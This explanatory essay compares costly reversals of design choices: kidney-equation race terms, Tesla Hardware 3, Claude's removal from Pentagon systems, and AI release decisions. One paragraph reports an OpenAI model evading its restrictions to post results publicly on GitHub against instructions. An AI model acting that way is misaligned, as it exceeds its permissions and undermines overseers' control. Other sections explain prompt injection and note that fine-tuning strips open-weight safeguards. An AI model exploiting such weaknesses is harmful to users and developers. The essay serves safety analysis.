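Doctors judge kidney function by how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Laboratories usually estimate this figure from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 also gave a higher estimate if the patient was Black. The equation is an algorithm but not machine learning, and a doctor could work it out on a calculator. According to *Kidney function estimation equations*, its developers built it with data from 8,254 people and validated it with data from another 3,896.

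Laboratories programmed the equation into their systems, and the US transplant system used its results. A patient with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the equation's estimate falls to about 20. If a Black patient's estimate fell by 2 points a year and the race term added 3 points, their waiting time would start 18 months later than for a non-Black patient with the same age, sex and blood tests.

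The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the problem in July 2020. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing alternatives. In September 2021 it recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation that does not use race.

By March 2022, 30% of laboratories had switched to the race-free equation for estimating kidney function. Two large companies accounted for most of the shift. Labcorp switched in February 2022 and Quest Diagnostics in July, and together they handle more than 40% of US test volume, according to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. By late October, 70% of recent reports in a database of 167 million patients used the new equation. Smaller laboratories were slower. A 2023 survey in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney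 Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* found that 65.8% of laboratories had adopted it.

Correcting past decisions was harder. In June 2022 the network that runs US transplant waiting lists required race-free estimates of kidney function for new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did not help Black patients already on the list. Hospitals also had to recalculate those patients' waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* dates this second requirement to July 2022, possibly through confusion with the rule for new patients, which took effect that month.

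The single-centre study shows how far one hospital had got by April 2024. Of 274 Black patients eligible for a correction:

- 109 received one, and gained 2.7 years of waiting time on average
- 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to prove their case
- 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died

The median gain was 1.7 years, and one patient gained 21 years. The hospital could calculate a new estimate in seconds, but only if someone had kept the old blood test result. These figures come from one hospital and may not be typical, but any hospital with incomplete records would have the same difficulty.

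An earlier accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Including race made the original equations more accurate, according to *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*. *Retaining Race* argues for keeping it because a given result from the 2009 equation corresponds to about the same measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients, while a result from the 2021 equation does not. It also says the rush to adopt the new equation prevented debate. The case against the race term rests largely on its consequences for patients. A study of when patients reached the transplant threshold could probably have revealed those consequences years earlier, but the developers were testing for accuracy.

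### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla introduced its Hardware 3 computer in 2019 and said that cars with it had the hardware to drive themselves. About 4 million cars worldwide have the computer, according to an estimate in Sina Auto's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), and some owners paid another $8,000 to $15,000 for the "Full Self-Driving" software.

Tesla's Hardware 3 computer fell behind well before chief executive Elon Musk acknowledged the problem to investors in April 2026. Cars with Hardware 3 had been stuck on version 12.6 of the software since early 2025, while newer cars moved on to version 14. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket* quotes Musk as saying that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving. Its memory bandwidth, or how fast it can read stored data, is an eighth of its successor's.

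A new computer also needs new cameras, and Tesla expects to change the wiring too. Musk has suggested building small factories to do the work. In August, Stumpf's *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't* described how a Polish hacker, Mike Gapinski, had put a newer computer into his 2022 Model 3 with very few other parts, reusing the existing camera cables. The car drove, although some error codes remained. Gapinski thinks Tesla could have offered a paid upgrade long ago. But Tesla would have to make the conversion reliable across several models and millions of cars, and take responsibility for any crashes it caused. At an assumed $1,000 per car, converting 4 million cars would cost $4 billion.

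Owners still don't know what they will get. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October the company skipped a question about upgrades that was among the five most popular with shareholders. In December, Musk agreed that owners could transfer the software they had bought to a newer car and get a discount on that car, but he gave no amount, date or conditions. That would shift much of the cost of the reversal to the owners, who would have to buy another car.

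No test in 2019 could have shown that Hardware 3 was powerful enough, because the software it was supposed to run did not exist. Tesla could have avoided much of the problem by not promising a result it couldn't test, or by designing the computer and cameras for easy replacement. It is also unclear whether the newer hardware is powerful enough, since cars with it still needed a supervising driver in December 2026.

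A retrofit would also leave Tesla's reliance on cameras unchanged. If cameras turned out not to be enough, Tesla would have to add another type of sensor to cars designed without it. US regulators have opened an investigation into a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in which the driver reportedly said he was using Tesla's partly automated system. Tesla says he had overridden it. The dispute was unresolved when Asianet Newsable reported it in June, so the crash is not yet evidence against the computer or the cameras.

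### Dangerous knowledge in a language model

The developer of a language model chooses its training text before knowing exactly what the model will learn. If the text includes detailed material on dangerous viruses, the model may learn facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually deal with this afterwards, by training the model further to refuse requests for such information or to suppress the knowledge.

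That remedy is weak when the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can download them and train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred training steps, or small adjustments to the weights, are consistently enough to undo existing protections. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it was better to remove the material before training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, then passed them to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to tell risky material from ordinary biology. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged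 document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best protections added after training could resist.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model. If a developer skipped the filter and later had to retrain the model from scratch, the second training run would use about 120 times as much computing power as the classifier. A company that keeps its weights private can respond with less computing, for example by blocking certain requests or withdrawing the model.

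The results have several limits. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version could answer about half the questions on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would score 25%. The test measures harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A larger model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains. The finding about unrelated subjects does not show whether a filtered model would still be useful to someone like a vaccine researcher.

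Filtered models could also use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. None of the protections in the study, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both further training and such information.

A check before training would work for a danger the developer already knows about, since the developer can search the training text for it. But a filter for biology does nothing about an ability nobody thought to look for.

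### Instructions and data in one channel

An AI agent that sorts e-mail receives the developer's instructions and the text of the e-mails as one continuous prompt. If an e-mail contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the agent may follow it. This weakness has been called prompt injection since 2022, but developers have continued to build language models into software that reads text from strangers.

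In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database treats something a user typed as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, or mark which text came from outside, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

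The advice is therefore to limit the damage by using ordinary software around the model to restrict what it can do. One proposal is that a model reading someone's text should have no more authority than that person. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is still unacceptable.

The proposal's author acknowledged that such a redesign would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to the news site The Record. The loss depends on what the system was meant to do. A program that only suggests a rank for an emergency call would lose almost nothing. An agent that sends ambulances by itself could not do so while reading a caller's words, because callers have no authority to send ambulances. A dispatcher would have to approve each decision, so the service would lose much of the labour saving it bought the agent for.

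Tests can easily reveal prompt injection, and researchers described it before most of today's agents existed. SQL injection has a similar history, even though it has a reliable remedy. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on vulnerable databases. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers keep adding language models to their software without planning for prompt injection.

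### Removing Claude from US defence systems

The US military has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and Claude was the first AI model approved to run on its classified networks. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline to stop using it. The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which extended the ban to defence contractors. The cause was a dispute over contract terms, not a technical fault. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes.

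By then a lot of other work relied on Claude. The military uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, to analyse intelligence and select targets. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Maven included prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. Staff had also created their own agents to search large amounts of data, and risked losing them.

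Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Approval can take longer still, and Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some of that delay was avoidable. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that, after the dispute began, newer suppliers said the military had cut the time to bring them onto classified networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months.

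Other effects are harder to measure. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle. *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*, in Financial Express, describes an internal memo that allowed exemptions for critical work with no viable alternative.

Accounts conflict over how quickly the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, and several said it was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon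 stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline). On either account, the Pentagon missed its deadline and took more than seven months.

It is also unclear whether the military is worse off. Michael says that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find xAI's Grok faster than both, but in March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Michael was defending his department's decision, and the contractor may have preferred a familiar tool.

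The change may not be final either. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1, about a month after a California court ruled for Anthropic in a related case, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic was still contesting the Washington ruling in November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). If Anthropic wins, some offices may want to switch back and pay part of the cost again.

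Settling the contract terms before building on Claude might have avoided the disagreement over them, which more testing of the model would not have predicted. Michael says that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier could fall behind its rivals. Testing a replacement for Claude in Maven would have shown how much depended on it.

### What made some changes cheap

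Even in these cases, some parts were easy to change. A laboratory could update its equation without changing any patient's record. In June 2026, Tesla began sending Hardware 3 cars a reduced version of its newer driving software, which required no physical work on the cars. Tesla says the update significantly improves safety, though some owners suspect it makes the computer overheat. The Pentagon could swap one model for another in minutes.

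| Case | Choice made | Problem recognised | What depended on it | What reversal took | Would an earlier test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race in kidney estimates | 2009 | Task force in 2020 | Laboratory systems, transplant waiting times | About two-thirds of laboratories switched by 2023; hospitals corrected waiting times patient by patient | Not an accuracy test, but probably a study of waiting times |
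| Tesla Hardware 3 | 2019 | Tesla's admission to investors in April 2026 | About 4 million cars | Unfinished, with no date for a retrofit | No, because the software did not exist |
| Dangerous knowledge in open models | Before training | Often after training | Every downloaded copy | A new training run, with no way to recall old copies | Yes, for dangers the developer knows about |
| Instructions and data in one channel | When developers build an agent | 2022 | Agents that read outside text | No complete remedy; limits on what agents may do | Yes, but developers went ahead |
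| Claude in US defence systems | From 2024 | Contract dispute in early 2026 | Maven, staff workflows, contractors | More than seven months | No, but a trial replacement would have shown the dependence |

A change was easy when one organisation controlled everything that had to change and the old version left nothing behind to correct. It was hard when someone had to replace parts in millions of cars, find old blood tests or persuade staff to give up a tool they liked. The number of people affected does not explain the difference. Labcorp and Quest changed the equation for more than 40% of US tests with two corporate decisions, while one hospital had to examine 274 patients' records individually. Prompt injection is a different problem, because developers don't yet have a design that removes the weakness without limiting what agents can do.

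Having the authority to require the change also helped. The kidney task force could only make recommendations, but the Department of Veterans Affairs and the transplant network made the new equation mandatory within a year. Hegseth's order also had legal force, but some staff resisted it because they thought the old tool was better and might soon return.

These cases attracted attention because reversal was slow, expensive or disputed, so they can't show how often reversal is this difficult. To find out, researchers would have to follow a random sample of early design choices for years, including those that nobody ever wanted to change.

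## Which choices to test hardest, and how to keep them reversible

A developer can't test every design choice exhaustively before release, so most of the effort should go to choices that would be hard to undo and whose faults a test could reveal. Economists have a method for comparing the value of such a test with the losses from the delay.

### What waiting is worth

The method comes from research on land-use decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development, and Henry published a similar analysis the same year. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government clears the forest now and later learns that it held valuable genetic material, the decision can't be reversed. If the government waits, it can still clear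 the forest later. Quasi-option value is the benefit of deciding with that extra information.

Suppose a new design for the ambulance program has an 80% chance of being good. A good design is worth €10 million, counting the benefit to patients. A bad one costs €30 million once handlers, hospitals and other software depend on it. The developer can release the design now or test it for a year. The test costs €1 million, including what patients lose through the delay, and reveals whether the design is good. If it is bad, the developer drops it.

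Release now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Test first: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

If the developer could easily reverse the design, so that a bad one meant a loss of only 3, releasing now would be worth 7.4, slightly more than testing first. The table also includes a weaker test that misses half of the bad designs.

| Loss if the design is bad | Release now | Test that finds every bad design | Test that misses half |
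|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 | 7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 30 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The perfect test is worth running when the loss is above 5, and the weaker one when it is above 10. In general, a test is worth running if its cost is less than the chance that the design is bad, times the share of bad designs the test catches, times the loss. A test that cannot catch the fault therefore wastes a year, however large the loss. If the loss is 30 and the delay costs more than 6, the developer should release at once, even if a perfect test is available.

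Irreversibility alone is not a reason to reject a design. This design would still be worth 2 even if no test were available. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher making the same point about development.

The formula is only as good as the estimates in it. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which accounting for the value of waiting mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits properly. The same is probably true of AI systems, since nobody can be sure that a design has an 80% chance of being good.

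### Ranking the choices

A developer could rank its design choices in four steps:

1. List the choices, including any that nobody remembers making. The ambulance program has three ranks only because the old calls did.
2. Estimate who and what will depend on each choice at full scale, and what it would take for all of them to change.
3. Estimate how long a fault would do harm before somebody noticed.
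4. Give the most testing to choices where the total loss could be large and a test could reveal the fault.

The time it takes to notice a fault can matter more than how harmful the fault is. In the stroke example, the missing rank causes 40 deaths a year across twenty services. If the services take two years to notice and three more to agree on a change, 200 people die. A badly set alert threshold might cause ten times as many deaths, 400 a year. But if the services pool their records, notice within a month and correct it the same day, about 33 people die.

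The table applies the steps to four choices in the ambulance system, using invented estimates. The alert threshold is the score above which the program flags a call as life-threatening.

| Choice | What depends on it at full scale | What a change would take | When a fault would show | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency categories | Screens, handlers, hospitals, official response times | 60,000 hours of work, and three years to agree | After years, in hospital records | The most |
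| Interface to dispatch software | Every dispatch supplier, and hospitals that read the data | Months of work by every supplier | Within hours for a breakdown; much later for missing information | High for what the format can carry, ordinary for the rest |
| Training data | The model, its test results, handlers' habits | Two weeks to retrain, then repeat tests | Months for common errors, years for small groups of callers | High for which callers it includes, moderate for the rest |
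| Alert threshold | Handlers' workload, hospitals' preparations | Minutes, plus a rerun of past calls | Days for false alarms, weeks for missed emergencies | Enough to meet the failure limit |

Testing the categories need not take long. Clinicians could sort a few thousand past calls into three, four and five ranks, then check in hospital records whether patients with the same rank needed the same response. For the interface, the developer could send an invented fourth rank to every dispatch system before launch and see which ones failed. An interface that accepts extra ranks also makes the categories easier to change.

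The ranking determines where to do extra testing, but every choice still has to meet the failure limit. A developer can correct a threshold in minutes, but the correction can't undo a patient's death, so the loss in the calculation has to include harm done before the reversal.

### Keeping a way back

Making a design reversible is an alternative to testing it. In the worked example, cutting the loss from 30 to 3 raises the value of immediate release by 5.4. A developer with no useful test, like Tesla with Hardware 3, could spend up to that much on reversibility. With the perfect test available, reversibility would be better only if it cost less than 0.4.

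Versioned interfaces let other software keep using an old format after the developer introduces a new one. Twenty services could then adopt the stroke rank one at a time, with the program sending "life-threatening" to those that hadn't yet switched. The developer would have to test every update in both formats, so it should set a date for ending support for the old one.

Rehearsing a rollback shows whether a service can return to its earlier version or procedure. The service could switch the program off for an hour every three months, with extra handlers on duty, and time the return to normal. It might discover that the earlier version can't read records the new one has written. The rehearsals would require extra staff and slow some calls.

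Keeping handlers in practice is harder. If they ranked a tenth of calls without the program, those would include 1,000 life-threatening calls a year. If handlers miss 1 in 200 of these alone and 1 in 1,000 with the program, they would miss four more emergencies a year. Giving each of 300 handlers eight hours a year in a simulator would take 2,400 paid hours and put no patient at risk. The service could also have handlers enter their own rank on live calls before they see the program's, though this would slow every call a little.

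Records are often the cheapest protection. Missing blood tests kept many Black kidney patients at one hospital from getting their waiting time corrected. The ambulance service should keep records of the calls, the program's rankings and the handlers' changes to them. It will have to pay for storage and protect callers' privacy.

The contract should give the service a copy of those records in a usable form, and a right to leave. Suppose leaving after three years of a five-year contract would cost €600,000 in remaining fees. The service should pay the developer €60,000 for the right to leave at that point without owing those fees if it thinks the chance of leaving is above 10%.

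Limiting the scale of a release reduces how many people would have to change if a design choice were reversed. A health ministry could allow five services to use the program for a year before the other fifteen. But if the program would cut missed emergencies from 50 a year to 10 at each service, the fifteen that waited would miss 600 more in total.

Review dates help prevent a service from keeping a program out of habit. Permission to use the program could expire after two years unless the medical director renewed it. The review takes staff time and can become a formality, so the service should use it to test at least one rival program on the same calls. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues more broadly for keeping alternatives available. By the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that nobody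 has a practical replacement. Gans cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors, and recommends public funding for AI designs that companies are neglecting.

### Choices with no way back

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a choice that is hard to reverse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model, such as monitoring use, cutting off an abuser, improving the safeguards or withdrawing the model. The developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. It can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users may not adopt it.

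*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every step before release more important. A developer can start with intermediate options, such as access for selected researchers, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends considering. But if the researchers receive the weights, one leaked copy is as permanent as a public release.

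Open weights can make it easier for users to reverse a change to a model. An ambulance service with its own copy can keep an old version for as long as it likes, because no company can withdraw it. It can also run the model privately and have anyone it chooses examine it. These benefits are a reason to publish weights, but only if the worst use of the model is tolerable, because the developer cannot stop that use later.

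Limited use can also have permanent effects. During an internal test at OpenAI, a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive records cited it. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled the method if it had been dangerous.

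### The case for releasing early

OpenAI advocates learning from use. It initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it was concerned about malicious use. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it then expected advanced AI to arrive in one leap, but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and says it also gives society time to adapt.

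OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, the company reported that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most. A test written before release would probably have focused on the feared forms.

Delay also does harm. If the ambulance program would prevent 40 missed emergencies a year, an unnecessary year of testing leaves 40 patients waiting in the wrong queue. Those patients are harder to identify than the ones the program would miss, so a cautious manager may give them too little weight.

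Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the company's account leans towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Such a rule would lead to the wrong choice in the worked example, where nobody can prove before the test that the design is bad, and it probably isn't, yet testing first is worth 7 and releasing now only 2. OpenAI does accept limits on early release, and says it may restrict riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the model's outputs.

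### When each side is right

Much depends on whether people can learn about a harm without exposing anyone to it. Writing about land development, Fisher and Hanemann contrast an oil company, which may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, with biologists, who can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing it. If only development provides the information, the case for some development is stronger, though one exploratory well may be enough.

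Gans combines this question with reversibility. In the table, an optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harms on present evidence, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| Where the evidence comes from | If people can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt sooner | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may adopt a little in order to learn |
| The laboratory | The chance to learn makes no difference to timing | Optimists should slow down; pessimists needn't change their plans |

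Even a pessimist can have reason to adopt a program sooner if it can be withdrawn. Suppose a program has an even chance of gaining 10 a year or losing 15, so a year's use loses 2.5 on average. If the first year shows which it is and the service can withdraw a bad program, the second year gains 5 on average, for a total gain of 2.5. If the service couldn't withdraw it, two years would lose 5 on average.

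Gans's model assumes that full use for one period reveals any harm. That is roughly true of the alert threshold, which the service can set cautiously and adjust as it learns. Faults in the urgency categories, however, may take years to appear. Old calls can provide much of the evidence about these faults before release. Early release is a poor way to learn about published weights, because the developer can't act on what it learns.

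The hardest choices are those that can be tested only in use and can't easily be undone. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) recommends that companies consider a pilot, which teaches them about their own organisation and leaves the larger decision open. A company that waits learns only what others find out. A pilot at one ambulance service could reveal a great deal about handlers' habits while nineteen others kept their old procedure.

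Regulators can apply the same idea to a whole technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a firm that may know more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm it causes. It shows mathematically that a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives society the best worst-case outcome. The regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows. If the firm chooses to grow more slowly than the cap allows, society benefits too. The model doesn't determine where to set the cap or how to enforce it.

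### Early rules can become fixed too

Companies also come to depend on safety rules, because they hire staff, buy software and write contracts to comply with them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, nevertheless argues for adopting rough safety practices early and revising them often, because mature ones could take decades. This argument concerns safety practices, not AI systems. The case for releasing a system early is weaker, because a company can replace a poor test procedure much more easily than it can recall a model.

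The argument is weaker for laws, which are slower to revise. Article 111(2) of the AI Act may protect old designs for years. A law can include its own review date, and OpenAI says it built revision into its safety framework to keep it from becoming rigid. But a company that can revise its rules easily can also relax one that is about to block a release. The ambulance service could avoid this by allowing changes to its failure limit only before anyone has seen results for the next version.
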